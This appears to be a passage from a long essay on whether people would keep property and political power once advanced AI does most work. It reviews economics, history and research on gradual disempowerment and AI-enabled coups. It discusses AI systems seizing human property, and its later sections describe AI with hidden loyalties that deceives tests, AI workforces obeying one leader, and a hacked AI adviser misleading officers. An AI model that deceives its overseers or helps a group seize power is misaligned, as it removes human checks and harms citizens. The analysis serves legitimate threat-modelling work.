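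In *Dos Capital* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same objection to Trammell and Patel's forecast that the richest owners and their heirs would end up with nearly everything. He agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but lists several that their essay leaves unstated. People have to survive, keep owning most of the capital, and invest sensibly among machines that think better than they do. Everyone also has to respect private claims of any size indefinitely, even claims to whole galaxies. Mowshowitz finds this last premise odd in an essay that recommends heavy taxes on wealth, since such taxes already override property rights to some degree.

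If voters stay in control, Mowshowitz expects them to tax or confiscate the most extreme fortunes. If they lose control, whoever takes it will decide who owns what, and he thinks AI systems would most likely be the ones to take it. Owners might still keep their property, but a model that assumes they will can't be used as evidence for that.

### Other assumptions that AI could break

Economists usually take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares people living among far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old living with parents. The parents can change what the child wants by explaining consequences, offering new experiences or applying pressure, which is one reason the law limits what adults may do with children. An owner who followed an AI adviser's recommendation on every decision might keep legal title to a fortune but have no real control over it. In an economic model, that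 person would still be a rich shareholder.

Models of markets also assume that someone can count the buyers and sellers. But a company can run a million copies of one AI system, change some and shut others down. If a thousand shops let copies of the same system set their prices, the shops might behave like one seller even though they are registered as separate businesses.

The line between capital and labour may blur too. Unlike a tractor, a farmer makes decisions, learns new jobs and belongs to nobody, but a factory can quickly build another tractor. AI systems might learn and decide like workers, yet be produced quickly like machines. People might own them, or they might own themselves. Slave economies also blurred this line, because slaveholders treated people as capital.

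Jakub Growiec, an economist in Warsaw, replaces the categories of capital and labour with hardware and software in his slides *Economics of Transformative AI* (2026). Hardware carries out physical actions and includes people's muscles as well as machines. Software provides the instructions and includes human thought as well as computer programs. For example, a surgeon's hands are hardware and the surgeon's knowledge is software. These categories describe production better once programs can think, but they leave open who owns the programs and receives the income.

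### Ten assumptions at 60% each

Kulveit uses simple arithmetic to show how fragile a forecast can be. Suppose a forecast assumes answers to ten open questions, each answer has a 60% chance of being right, and a wrong answer to any of them could reverse the result. The chance that all ten are right is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

This holds only if the assumptions are independent. When two assumptions each have a 60% chance of being right, the chance that both are right is 36% if they are independent, 60% if they are always either both right or both wrong, and 20% if they are right together as rarely as possible.

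Many of the assumptions behind economic forecasts are likely to be right or wrong together, because they depend on whether people keep effective control of AI. Suppose there is an even chance that people do, and that each of the ten assumptions has a 90% chance of being right if they do and a 30% chance if they don't. Each assumption still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten are right is about 17%, almost 30 times Kulveit's figure.

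Conflicts between assumptions favor the opposite conclusion. Kulveit's example is an economist who treats AI as capital that anyone can copy, but relies on comparative advantage to keep people in well-paid work. Comparative advantage gives workers little protection if an AI's owner can start a second copy instead of taking the first one off another job.

A wrong assumption also doesn't always overturn the forecast. If each error did so only half the time, the forecast would have an 80% chance of surviving each question and about an 11% chance of surviving all ten. Some conclusions don't depend on every assumption. Labour's share of income could collapse whether or not AI systems became consumers, for example, but a forecast of which families will own the world in 2150 fails if states stop enforcing those families' claims. Kulveit has given the central assumptions of Trammell and Patel's essay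 roughly a 1 in 100 chance of holding, a personal judgement that can't be derived from a count of assumptions.

### Why the strong might protect the weak's property

The best argument that property would last is that powerful owners need it too. Guive Assadi develops this argument in *The case for AI property rights* (2025). He works at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, so he has a commercial interest in a future with very capable AI.

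Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, which he values at about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. They could change the Constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. He accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason they don't do it is that everyone else would wonder whose property was next.

The arithmetic supports him. Seizing $1 trillion and dividing it among all other Americans would give them about $3,000 each. But American households own well over $100 trillion, so if the seizure frightened investors enough to reduce the value of everything else by 1%, they would together lose at least as much as they gained.

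Assadi thinks the same logic could restrain AI systems even if people no longer did any useful work. Suppose many kinds of AI system own assets and trade with one another, and the strongest ones seize everything that people own. Weaker systems would learn that an owner who stops being useful can lose everything. Since newer models keep replacing older ones, almost every system could expect to stop being useful one day. The weaker systems might then invest less, demand higher pay, or threaten to destroy the computers that the stronger ones wanted to take.

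The temptation to seize people's property depends partly on how much they still own. If people own 10% of all wealth and AI systems own the rest, the AI systems gain from seizing people's share unless doing so reduces the value of their own holdings by more than about 11%. If people own only 1%, a fall of just over 1% makes the seizure a net loss. So people's property could become safer as their share shrank, as long as taking it still alarmed other owners. But those owners might also find it easier to ignore the fate of a small and clearly separate group.

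### Property for AI systems

Assadi concludes that AI systems should be able to own property, but only future systems whose goals stay fairly consistent from one situation to the next. They could refuse work, earn wages, sign contracts and buy land or shares. Nobody would own such a system, but people could still own data centres, land and companies.

An AI system with savings would have something to lose in a rebellion. Writers on AI risk often imagine a system that wants only to make paperclips and destroys humanity for the materials. Assadi points out that such a system could instead get a job and buy paperclips, which would be much less risky than a war. He adds that AI companies would have a stronger reason to solve alignment, because they would recover the cost of training a system only if it chose to pay them back.

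Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, objected that a company that can train a system to hand over its wages can probably also train it not to rob people, so property rights would add little. Assadi replied that the first systems may well be easy to align, but their successors' values could drift over many generations, and property rights would then protect people when alignment no longer did. He guessed that the risk of a disaster such as human extinction would be 5–10% if governments followed his advice and perhaps twice that if they didn't, but he gave no calculation for either figure.

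The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a similar proposal, based on a different argument, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that current law puts people and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damages, the two sides could make many small trades, and each would have a reason to keep the other around for future trades.

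Assadi points out that this argument assumes AI systems would want to buy human labour. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. Salib and Goldstein replied that people might keep an advantage in producing some goods, and that spending tends to shift towards whatever remains hard to automate. Both answers weaken as automation nears completion. Assadi's argument would still apply then, because it requires only that AI systems need to trust one another.

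The economist Robin Hanson made the case for shared law much earlier, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compares a future run by far more capable robots to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. Retirees have few skills to offer, but their new neighbours don't have to value their work or share most of their values, as long as they obey the law and leave the retirees' savings alone. In a rich enough economy, even a small income from old investments could then pay for a comfortable life.

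Hanson's argument holds only if robots use the same law among themselves as they use with people. Retirees abroad are safe when the courts that protect their savings also protect the judges' savings. If robots had separate courts for people, they could abolish those courts without losing anything.

### A law that leaves people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect something like that split. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept for the sake of argument that AI systems might need laws and property. But they point out that people never extended their own laws and property rights to the dodo, and often didn't extend them to people from other cultures. Mowshowitz likewise thinks AI systems could agree to take what people own while still respecting one another's claims.

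Slavery in the United States shows that a legal system can protect one group's property and deny another group basic rights for generations. Courts protected white people's land and contracts while allowing them to own black people. Most white Americans had little reason to fear being enslaved next, because the law drew the line by race. The line between people and AI systems would be at least as easy to draw.

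Assadi accepts that his argument would fail if AI systems settled on a rule that only AI systems can own things. It would also fail if they could coordinate so well that they didn't need property to keep the peace, or if one system became so powerful that it didn't need to reassure anyone. He considers a single dominant system unlikely, partly because he gives only a 5–10% chance to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. The estimates that Chan and colleagues averaged point to a higher chance, though they are very uncertain.

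As for a rule against human owners, Assadi argues that most ways of dividing the world into two groups don't lead to war, even when the dividing line is obvious. If AI spreads gradually, companies will contain both people and many kinds of AI system, and conflicts might just as easily be between mixed groups. He points out that Amazon doesn't take ice cream from a man who sells it on a beach, even though the company is vastly better organised and the man may never understand how it works.

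The comparison between Amazon and the ice cream seller leaves out the state, which is stronger than both and would punish Amazon for robbing him. If AI systems ran the police, the courts and the army, people might have no stronger party to turn to.

In the AXRP interview, Filan also asked why people kill pigs without worrying that this sets an example for AI. Assadi answered that pigs can't keep their side of a bargain, and that most people have never thought about how AI might treat them. AI systems, by contrast, would know that more capable ones were coming. That gives them a reason to think about precedent, but they would still have to decide whether robbing people was a precedent for robbing AI systems.

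Whether people kept their property could depend on how closely it was tied to property owned by AI systems. If people and AI systems held shares in the same companies, lent to one another and used the same courts, cancelling the human claims would leave lenders with bad debts and companies with disputed owners. Many AI systems would lose money immediately. A seizure would do much less damage if people's assets sat in separate funds under separate rules. It would also alarm fewer owners if most AI-owned wealth belonged to copies of one system, because the copies might trust one another completely.

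### Keeping everything except a share of the future

People could keep all their property and still end up with a tiny share of the economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes how this could happen in a framework where production needs physical capital, such as robots and computers, and the thinking that directs it. Once AI can do all the thinking and keeps improving, physical capital becomes the scarce input and receives almost all income.

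At first, people own the AI companies and receive the profits. Later, AI systems might manage that money for their own purposes, either because companies had handed them more and more decisions to stay competitive or because the systems had taken control. If AI systems still respected human ownership of physical capital, people and AI systems would accumulate capital side by side in a dual economy. Growiec and colleagues expect the human share to shrink towards zero.

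They describe this as a scenario and don't derive it from how much each side saves or earns. It requires AI-owned capital to keep growing faster than human-owned capital. Suppose people start with 90% of all capital, and their capital grows by 5% a year while AI-owned capital grows by 10%. AI systems own half of all capital after about 47 years. After a century, people own 8% of the total, although their capital has grown to more than 130 times its original size.

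AI systems' wealth might grow faster than people's because AI systems earned wages that people no longer could, spent less, or invested better. People who owned the same assets and reinvested the same share of their returns would fall behind only because of the wages. The human share could therefore shrink much more slowly than in the example, or level off if AI systems spent heavily on their own goals.

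Whether AI systems or foreigners own a country's robots makes no difference to people's incomes, and Growiec and colleagues model both cases the same way. Inequality among people might even fall again as the human economy became a slow-growing part of a much larger one. But both economies would need energy, land and minerals from the same planet. The AI systems could outbid people for them, which would be legal but could leave anyone without land or savings unable to afford food. Growiec and colleagues also consider a last scenario, in which AI systems ignore human property and take all physical capital. People would then receive whatever the systems chose to give them, possibly nothing.

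A smaller human share of wealth might not be safer. If people owned 1% of all wealth but much of the best land for power plants, AI owners might gain far more from taking that land than one would expect from the 1% figure.

### Rich groups that lacked the force to defend themselves

Some historical evidence supports each side, although no past ruler could replace all human work. Each group in the table held valuable property but lacked the force to protect it.

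| Group | What the rulers did | What the rulers needed from the group |
|---|---|---|
| English monasteries, 1536–1540 | Took their land and sold much of it | Very little |
| Cherokee farmers, 1830s | Forced them off their land | Little besides the land itself |
| Russian factory owners and landlords, 1917–1921 | Took their property without compensation | Skills that the new rulers thought they could replace |
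| Aztec royal family, after 1521 | Made them Spanish nobles | Help in governing people who already obeyed them |
| Farmers of northern China, 1200s | Let them keep farming and taxed them | Taxes |
| Rulers of Hyderabad, under the British | Left them their lands and titles | Cheap local government |

All of these examples except the monasteries come from Assadi, who chose them to support an argument. The full set is not a random sample, but it suggests which conditions mattered.

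Conquerors gained more from the Aztec nobles, the Chinese farmers and the rulers of Hyderabad by leaving them in place than by dispossessing them. According to a famous story, the Mongols considered turning northern China into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, explained how much tax its farmers could pay. Full automation would remove the protection that comes from being useful, because AI owners would not need people to grow food, pay taxes or keep order.

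Russia is Assadi's main evidence that expropriation ruins an economy. Under War Communism, the Bolsheviks took over industry, seized grain from peasants and banned private trade. Assadi reports that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. The world war and the civil war caused part of this collapse, so the figures overstate the effect of expropriation. The Bolsheviks went ahead because they expected expropriation to make Russia richer, and the prospect of economic damage protects owners only if those in power foresee it and care about it. When Lenin allowed private trade again in 1921, most former owners of large factories and estates did not get their property back.

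The Cherokee had gone a long way towards joining the American system. They had signed treaties with the federal government, taken up modern farming, and adopted a government modelled on that of the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their land. But settlers wanted the land, President Andrew Jackson supported removal, and in 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee to move west. Assadi considers this a damaging mistake even for the United States, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and fought harder. But white Americans' own property stayed secure, so breaking promises to one group did not destroy the whole system.

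England's monasteries are an even clearer case. Henry VIII closed more than 800 religious houses in about four years and sold much of their land to other landowners, who then had a strong interest in making the seizure permanent. When his daughter Mary restored the Catholic Church in the 1550s, she had to let them keep what they had bought. Property rights now protected the new owners, and the monks could not use them to recover their land.

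Assadi regards the British colonisation of Tasmania as the closest match to what people fear from AI. Colonists killed many Aboriginal Tasmanians and exiled most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many of them died, although Aboriginal Tasmanians still live in the state. He stresses that the gap in technology was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a legal system. Gradual AI progress would give people and AI systems time to build a shared one. The Cherokee case suggests that shared institutions help only while those who control the army obey them.

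Pensioners and heirs are more secure today, even though many do no paid work. They can vote in democracies, and the laws that protect their savings also protect those of judges, officers and ministers. The rulers of Hyderabad had no comparable protection. They kept their lands while the British needed them to govern, but India's army took over their state in 1948, little more than a year after the British left.

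## Would citizens keep political power once their labour was not needed?

Owners who cannot defend their own property depend on the state to protect it, and in a democracy citizens influence the state mainly by voting. People who lose their jobs can still vote. But governments have always needed most of the people they rule to pay taxes, fight wars, staff offices and keep the economy running. If rulers share power because of that need, full automation would remove one of their main reasons for sharing it.

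### Why rulers extended the vote

In the nineteenth century, elites in much of Europe gave the vote to poorer people who were likely to use it to raise taxes on the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elites feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises alone.

In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but only a fraction µ of the economy survives it. In quiet years µ is zero, so nobody revolts. In a crisis, such as a depression or a lost war, µ is high enough to make revolt tempting. A crisis occurs in any given year with probability q.

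During a crisis, the elite can pay the poor or give them the vote. The payments stop when the crisis ends, because the elite are then stronger again and nobody can force them to continue. This is a commitment problem, since the elite can't credibly promise not to use their renewed strength. The vote lasts beyond the crisis and lets the poor majority set taxes itself.

For example, suppose a country's average income is 25 and the poorest 90% earn 10 each. A revolt that destroyed half the economy would leave each poor person with about 14 a year. If the poor could vote, a 40% tax shared equally would give each of them 16, so they would prefer the vote to a revolt. Temporary payments at the same rate would give them 16 in crisis years and 10 in other years. Patient people would prefer these payments to a revolt only if crises occurred in at least about two years out of three. If crises were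 rarer, only the vote would prevent a revolt.

The model therefore predicts that well-organised workers may wait longer for the vote, because a constant threat makes promises of payment believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, built a welfare state decades before it became a full democracy in 1919. Britain's electoral reforms fit the model as concessions to avoid revolution. When Earl Grey introduced reform in 1831, he told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots in London's Hyde Park in 1866 came shortly before the reform of 1867, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

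*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on democracy, questions whether fear of revolt was the main cause. Countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic, and Libyans, who owned 15.5 guns per 100 people, still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. It argues that rulers' need for soldiers for mass armies, taxes to pay for wars, and educated workers mattered more. Most European laws on universal suffrage were passed around the time of major wars. But gun ownership is a weak test of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, because strikes and riots can threaten a government without guns.

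The two explanations imply different warning signs. If rulers shared power because they feared revolt, citizens would lose influence once AI could suppress unrest, even if most people still had jobs. If rulers shared power because they needed workers and soldiers, citizens would lose influence as machines replaced them.

### What AI would change in the model

The 2000 model doesn't treat work or repression separately, so applying it to AI takes some interpretation. AI would most directly change µ, which determines what people can gain from a revolt. If AI could identify organisers early and machines could guard every data centre, a revolt would fail even in a crisis, so µ would in effect always be zero and the elite would have no reason to offer payments or votes. A later book by Acemoglu and Robinson, quoted on the blog *Thought Provokers*, also lists strikes among the threats that force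 elites to make concessions, but a strike costs an employer very little if machines can do the strikers' work.

But AI could also make revolt more tempting. If the average income in the example rose tenfold to 250 while the poor still earned 10, the poor would gain from a revolt even if it destroyed 95% of the economy. According to this model, great inequality would weaken citizens only if revolt became almost hopeless, which depends more on police and armies than on jobs.

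Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that elites can't take back the vote. This is the assumption that matters most for existing democracies. They drop it in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, where elites may stage a coup because democracy redistributes too much of their income. Very unequal countries may then swing between democracy and dictatorship, or end up with a repressive government. AI could increase inequality and so give owners more to gain from ending democracy.

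### Paying people or repressing them

A newer model, in *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026), includes automation directly. Workers choose whether to join a revolt without knowing exactly how strong the regime is. Those who stay at home keep their wages. Those who join receive a benefit that grows with income from capital if the revolt succeeds, but get nothing and suffer the consequences if it fails. Automation reduces wages relative to income from capital, which makes joining more attractive. Each firm ignores its own small contribution to the risk of revolt, so firms automate more than owners as a group would like.

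A state that acts for the owners can limit automation, redistribute income or repress the workers. As automation advances, it takes larger transfers to prevent a revolt, while repression costs a fixed share of output. If repression costs 10% of output and the necessary transfers rise from 5% to 20%, the state will at some point switch from paying workers to repressing them, even though the country has become richer. If the country starts as a democracy, the owners eventually support a coup as capital grows.

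If the threat of revolt is very weak, however, small transfers are enough to prevent one, and the state keeps paying them. AI could therefore lead the state to switch to force sooner by making repression cheaper, or it could weaken the threat of revolt and leave people with a modest income and no way to demand more.

The model divides people into workers, who live on wages, and capitalists, who own everything else. It would fit less well if most families owned enough shares to lose from a revolt. For most of the analysis, it also assumes that the state already serves the owners, which is part of what critics of the argument dispute. Acemoglu and colleagues give examples of both responses. Mexico's government repressed miners who feared that machines would replace them, while US authorities found new ways to compensate workers after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943.

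### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a government that lives on AI income to a rentier state, which is political scientists' term for a state that earns most of its money from a resource such as oil instead of from its citizens' work. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those in power through votes or unrest. Once AI does the work, schools, roads and health care no longer pay for themselves through higher tax revenue.

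They apply this to jobs that people might want humans to keep. Parents may always prefer a human teacher, but a state that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. The curse could also be stronger than the one from oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries. Even a ruler with plenty of oil also needs human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

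Drago and Laine's own examples show that oil income doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea, each ruled by one man since the 1970s, both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109. Research that Drago and Laine quote suggests that rulers become generous when they see a threat to their survival. This fits the fear-of-revolt explanation better than a simple link between taxes and welfare, but it also implies that rulers would have less reason to be generous if AI removed those threats.

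*Position* (2026) uses the same oil analogy to argue that governments should pass a "token tax" on AI before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. It wrongly includes Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty. The analogy also counts against the tax, because the tax would make governments depend more on AI companies and less on their citizens.

### Does oil really weaken democracy?

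In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were more likely to be authoritarian, both inside and outside the Middle East. He tested three possible reasons: oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for stronger security forces, and it brings growth without the education and new kinds of work that tend to help democracy.

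Comparisons between countries can mislead. A country may depend on oil because war or weak courts held back its other industries, and the same problems may have held back democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) therefore followed each country over time, and found no pattern of countries becoming less democratic as they came to depend more on oil or minerals. According to Andersen and Ross, the published version of the study used data from 1800 to 2006. A drawback of such a long period is that it includes years when oil could do less to make governments less dependent on taxpayers, because in many countries foreign companies kept much of the oil profit until governments nationalised the industry, often in the 1970s.

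Later work hasn't settled the dispute. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, found no robust long-run effect of oil on three measures of democracy and rights. In *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, Treisman (2010) found that even large increases in resource income barely change the political system of a country whose oil industry is already well established. But in a 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross still found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. That claim is narrower and better supported than the claim that oil destroys democracies, although Haber and Menaldo's results count against both.

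Norway was already a democracy when companies found its first major oil field in 1969. Norwegian women had won the vote in national elections in 1913. The country has remained democratic, and it invests much of its oil income in a national fund. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a large new source of income. But by Drago and Laine's figures, oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue. The government still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway can't show what would happen if a government needed none of these.

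### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose control without anyone planning to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the economy, culture and the state mostly serve people because all three need people to function. AI could replace people in each one separately, through many decisions that seem sensible at the time.

| System | Why it serves people now | What AI could change | How this could affect the other systems |
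|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work and spend the wages | AI does the work and makes more of the spending decisions | AI companies pay for lobbying and advertising |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them | AI creates, selects and passes on more of what people see | Voters and customers come to accept the replacement of people |
| State | It needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials | AI companies pay the taxes, and machines do the work of government | Governments favour AI companies and use AI to influence opinion |

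The argument about culture is the least familiar. An idea that seriously harms the communities that adopt it usually dies out with them, which limits how harmful ideas can become. But AI systems could keep spreading an idea after it had ruined the people who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and mostly harmless example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later systems, and even another company's model could imitate Sydney after a few lines of instruction. This shows how a pattern can pass between AI systems. It does not show that culture can continue without people, because Sydney spread through people who found it entertaining.

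Changes in the three systems could reinforce one another. A company that replaces its staff with AI has more money to lobby against limits on automation. If the lobbying works, other companies automate too, and the government collects more of its revenue from AI and less from wages. Ministers then have more to lose by restricting AI companies. Voters who get their news and advice from those companies' systems may see less reason to object. Companies and countries that decline to automate risk losing business to those that do, or falling behind them militarily.

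Using one system to correct another can also backfire. Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only shift the burden, because citizens' welfare would depend even more on a government that needed them less. Rules to protect culture from AI would also give officials more control over what people can say and read.

At first, people might get richer while having less say in decisions. In the worst case, they would lose so much influence that they could not secure food or land. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if every AI system did what its controller asked, so alignment alone would not prevent it. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

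They explain how the three systems could push one another in the same direction, but not how strongly. Corporate lobbying could also provoke voters to demand limits, and job losses could unite people who had never agreed politically. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress if voters reacted while their votes still decided who governed. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether people recognise the danger while the government still relies on them.

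### Could people keep power without working?

Retired people show that some citizens can have political power without a job, but not that a whole population could. Governments compete for their votes and rarely dare to cut their pensions. But those votes, like their savings, depend on a system that also protects workers, soldiers and officials, most of whom expect to retire. A government that cancelled elections to save money on pensions would face resistance from people whose work it needed.

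Institutions can also outlast the conditions that created them. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the vote is permanent, partly because people who can vote form parties, which makes them harder to exclude again. Civil society groups and courts offer further protection. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that these protections matter but argues that they depend on how power is distributed. Courts, for example, rely on officials and police officers to carry out their rulings. If machines did that work, the protection would depend on whose orders they followed.

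AI might strengthen citizens as well as rulers. Panagopoulou (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, suggests that it could give people new ways to take part in decisions. For example, it could summarise thousands of comments on a planning proposal or help someone without a lawyer challenge a benefits ruling. These tools would make it easier for people to express what they want, but they wouldn't oblige anyone to listen. Drago and Laine propose giving everyone an AI system that works for them and a stake in the AI economy, which might create that obligation. A government that taxed the AI income of millions of small owners would need their cooperation far more than one that collected the same sum from five companies. But this works only if the small owners' systems can compete with those of large companies.

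Politicians may also still need public support to defeat their rivals. According to one theory of democratisation, parties extended the vote to win over the new voters. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this for Britain, where the Conservatives lost the election of 1868 just after passing the reform of 1867. The reform had increased the number of voters by 145% in the boroughs but only 45% in the counties, where the party was strongest. Even so, once poorer men could vote, parties had to compete for their support, and between 1906 and 1914 a Liberal government introduced state pensions and health insurance. Competition for votes could still protect citizens after automation, but only while losing an election meant losing office. Politicians who could gain power by controlling computers or armed machines would have less reason to court voters, and one of them might try to seize power suddenly.

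### What a slow shift would look like

A country could keep holding free elections that decide less and less. Every British law still needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. The monarch kept the formal power long after losing the practical ability to use it, and the same could happen to voters' power over AI.

The early stages might look like good government. Ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Tax offices would make fewer mistakes, crime would fall, and officials would take fewer bribes. Parliament would still vote on every bill, but members might need another AI system to understand the bills. Police could prevent violent protests and perhaps peaceful ones. Governments would still change after elections, but new ministers would inherit the same systems and depend on the same companies to run them.

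Elections can fail to redistribute income even without AI. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues explain in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* that democracy may do little to reduce inequality if richer people capture it. A wealthy group can finance parties, own newspapers or hire the experts who write the rules while elections continue. Concentrated AI income would give such a group more money to spend on this.

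Measuring the shift is difficult. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular content people still create. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich states. A large rise in that share would show that governments depended less on taxing people's work, but the same rise would occur in a country that successfully shared AI's gains.

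General measures of democracy would also be hard to interpret, because a further decline would not show that AI was the cause. The review by von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were already becoming more autocratic in 2023, when AI did very little of the work of government. A better test would be whether a government elected on a promise to tax or restrict AI companies could do so. If it could pass the law but not enforce it, because its tax offices, courts and police relied on those companies' systems, elections would no longer control the most important part of the economy.

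## Could a small group use AI to take over a state?

A president or general who wants to seize power today needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep working, and most of the public to put up with the result. Each of these people decides partly by guessing what the others will do. AI could help a small group by replacing these people or by changing what they expect each other to do.

### How coups work today

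In *Seizing Power*, a study of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. Few officers want to fight their own army, and nearly all want to end up on the winning side. Singh rejects the views of other writers who treat a coup as a battle that the stronger side wins or as a vote among officers.

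Suppose an officer gains 1 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 4 by joining one that fails, and neither gains nor loses by staying out. An officer does better by joining only if the chance of success is above 80%. If every officer puts the chance at 50%, they all stay out and the coup fails. If a broadcast raises their estimate to 90%, they all join and the coup succeeds, although nobody's opinion of the government has changed.

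Plotters therefore try to make success look certain, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. In episode 46 of AXRP (2025), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought describes a tactic from Singh's book in which the plotters gather the senior generals, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone dares to object. A tenth of an army can win this way if the rest don't know how many of them would resist.

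Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts Singh's basic idea but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, rebel officers held much of central Tokyo until the emperor, whose authority they regarded as divine, ordered the army to crush them. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that several coups failed even though the plotters held the national broadcaster. In Turkey in 2016, rebels took over a television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country by mobile phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

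A fairly small force can take a capital, but even a group that has won over the army needs much wider cooperation to run a country. In March 1920, supporters of the German official Wolfgang Kapp took Berlin, but workers went on strike, civil servants refused to carry out his orders, and he gave up within days. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power after discontent spread through society.

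### Three ways to need fewer people

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways advanced AI could free plotters from these limits. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

| Source of power | What AI must be able to do | Check that it removes | Who could use it most easily |
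|---|---|---|---|
| AI workforce loyal to one leader | Do the work of soldiers and officials | People's ability to refuse orders | A head of state or senior officer |
| Hidden loyalties | Secretly serve one person while passing other people's tests | Inspection by buyers and regulators | The head of an AI company |
| Exclusive access | Plan, persuade, hack or design weapons far better than rivals can | Opponents' ability to respond | A company head or senior official |

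A head of state could build a loyal AI workforce openly. Military AI today follows its operators' instructions, and the operators are responsible for staying within the law. If machines replace the operators but still follow every instruction, nobody is left to refuse an illegal one. Davidson thinks a US president could argue, as commander-in-chief, that robot soldiers should simply obey the president. He believes this would violate the Constitution's intention but isn't confident that the text rules it out. Even 10% of the machines could be enough for a takeover if they obeyed the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

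An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the army or ministry that uses it, but secretly puts someone else's interests first. Researchers have built simple systems that conceal their goals. Davidson and his co-authors considered these easy to detect, and thought that in 2025 a company would have found it very hard to hide a loyalty in a major product. They expect hiding one to become easier once AI does most of a company's research, because fewer employees would be in a position to notice. Investigators might still discover the deception years later, a risk the plotter would avoid with an openly loyal workforce.

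Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested another deterrent. A company head who can build a system that deceives everyone else has reason to fear being deceived too. Davidson replied that the company might have much better tests than outsiders. But he agreed that a plotter would probably have to rush the system into the armed forces before rival companies supplied theirs, and that a company worried about misaligned AI would hesitate to rush.

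A small group could gain exclusive access to the best AI systems because few companies can afford to compete, or because few people within a company can use its best systems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a system that matched a human expert, if each copy needed as much computing power as a human brain. Today many employees need access to the newest systems to do their jobs. If AI took over those jobs, a few executives might be the only people with access. They could then use the systems to obtain the other two sources of power, for example by asking how to persuade a government to buy machines that obey the executives.

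### Routes to power

Plotters could stage a military coup with machines that obey them openly, machines secretly loyal to them, or machines they have hacked. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyberattack can take control of a country's weapons as well as disable them, which would make such attacks attractive to foreign enemies too. Hacking enough weapons at once would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of them and reused the same software.

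AI could also help plotters whose army is still made up of people. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it and make it tell every officer at the same moment that the rest of the army already supports the coup. If Singh is right about how officers decide, this could work better than seizing a television station, because each officer would get the news privately from a source they trusted. The plan could fail if officers phoned one another or checked the claim with a different system.

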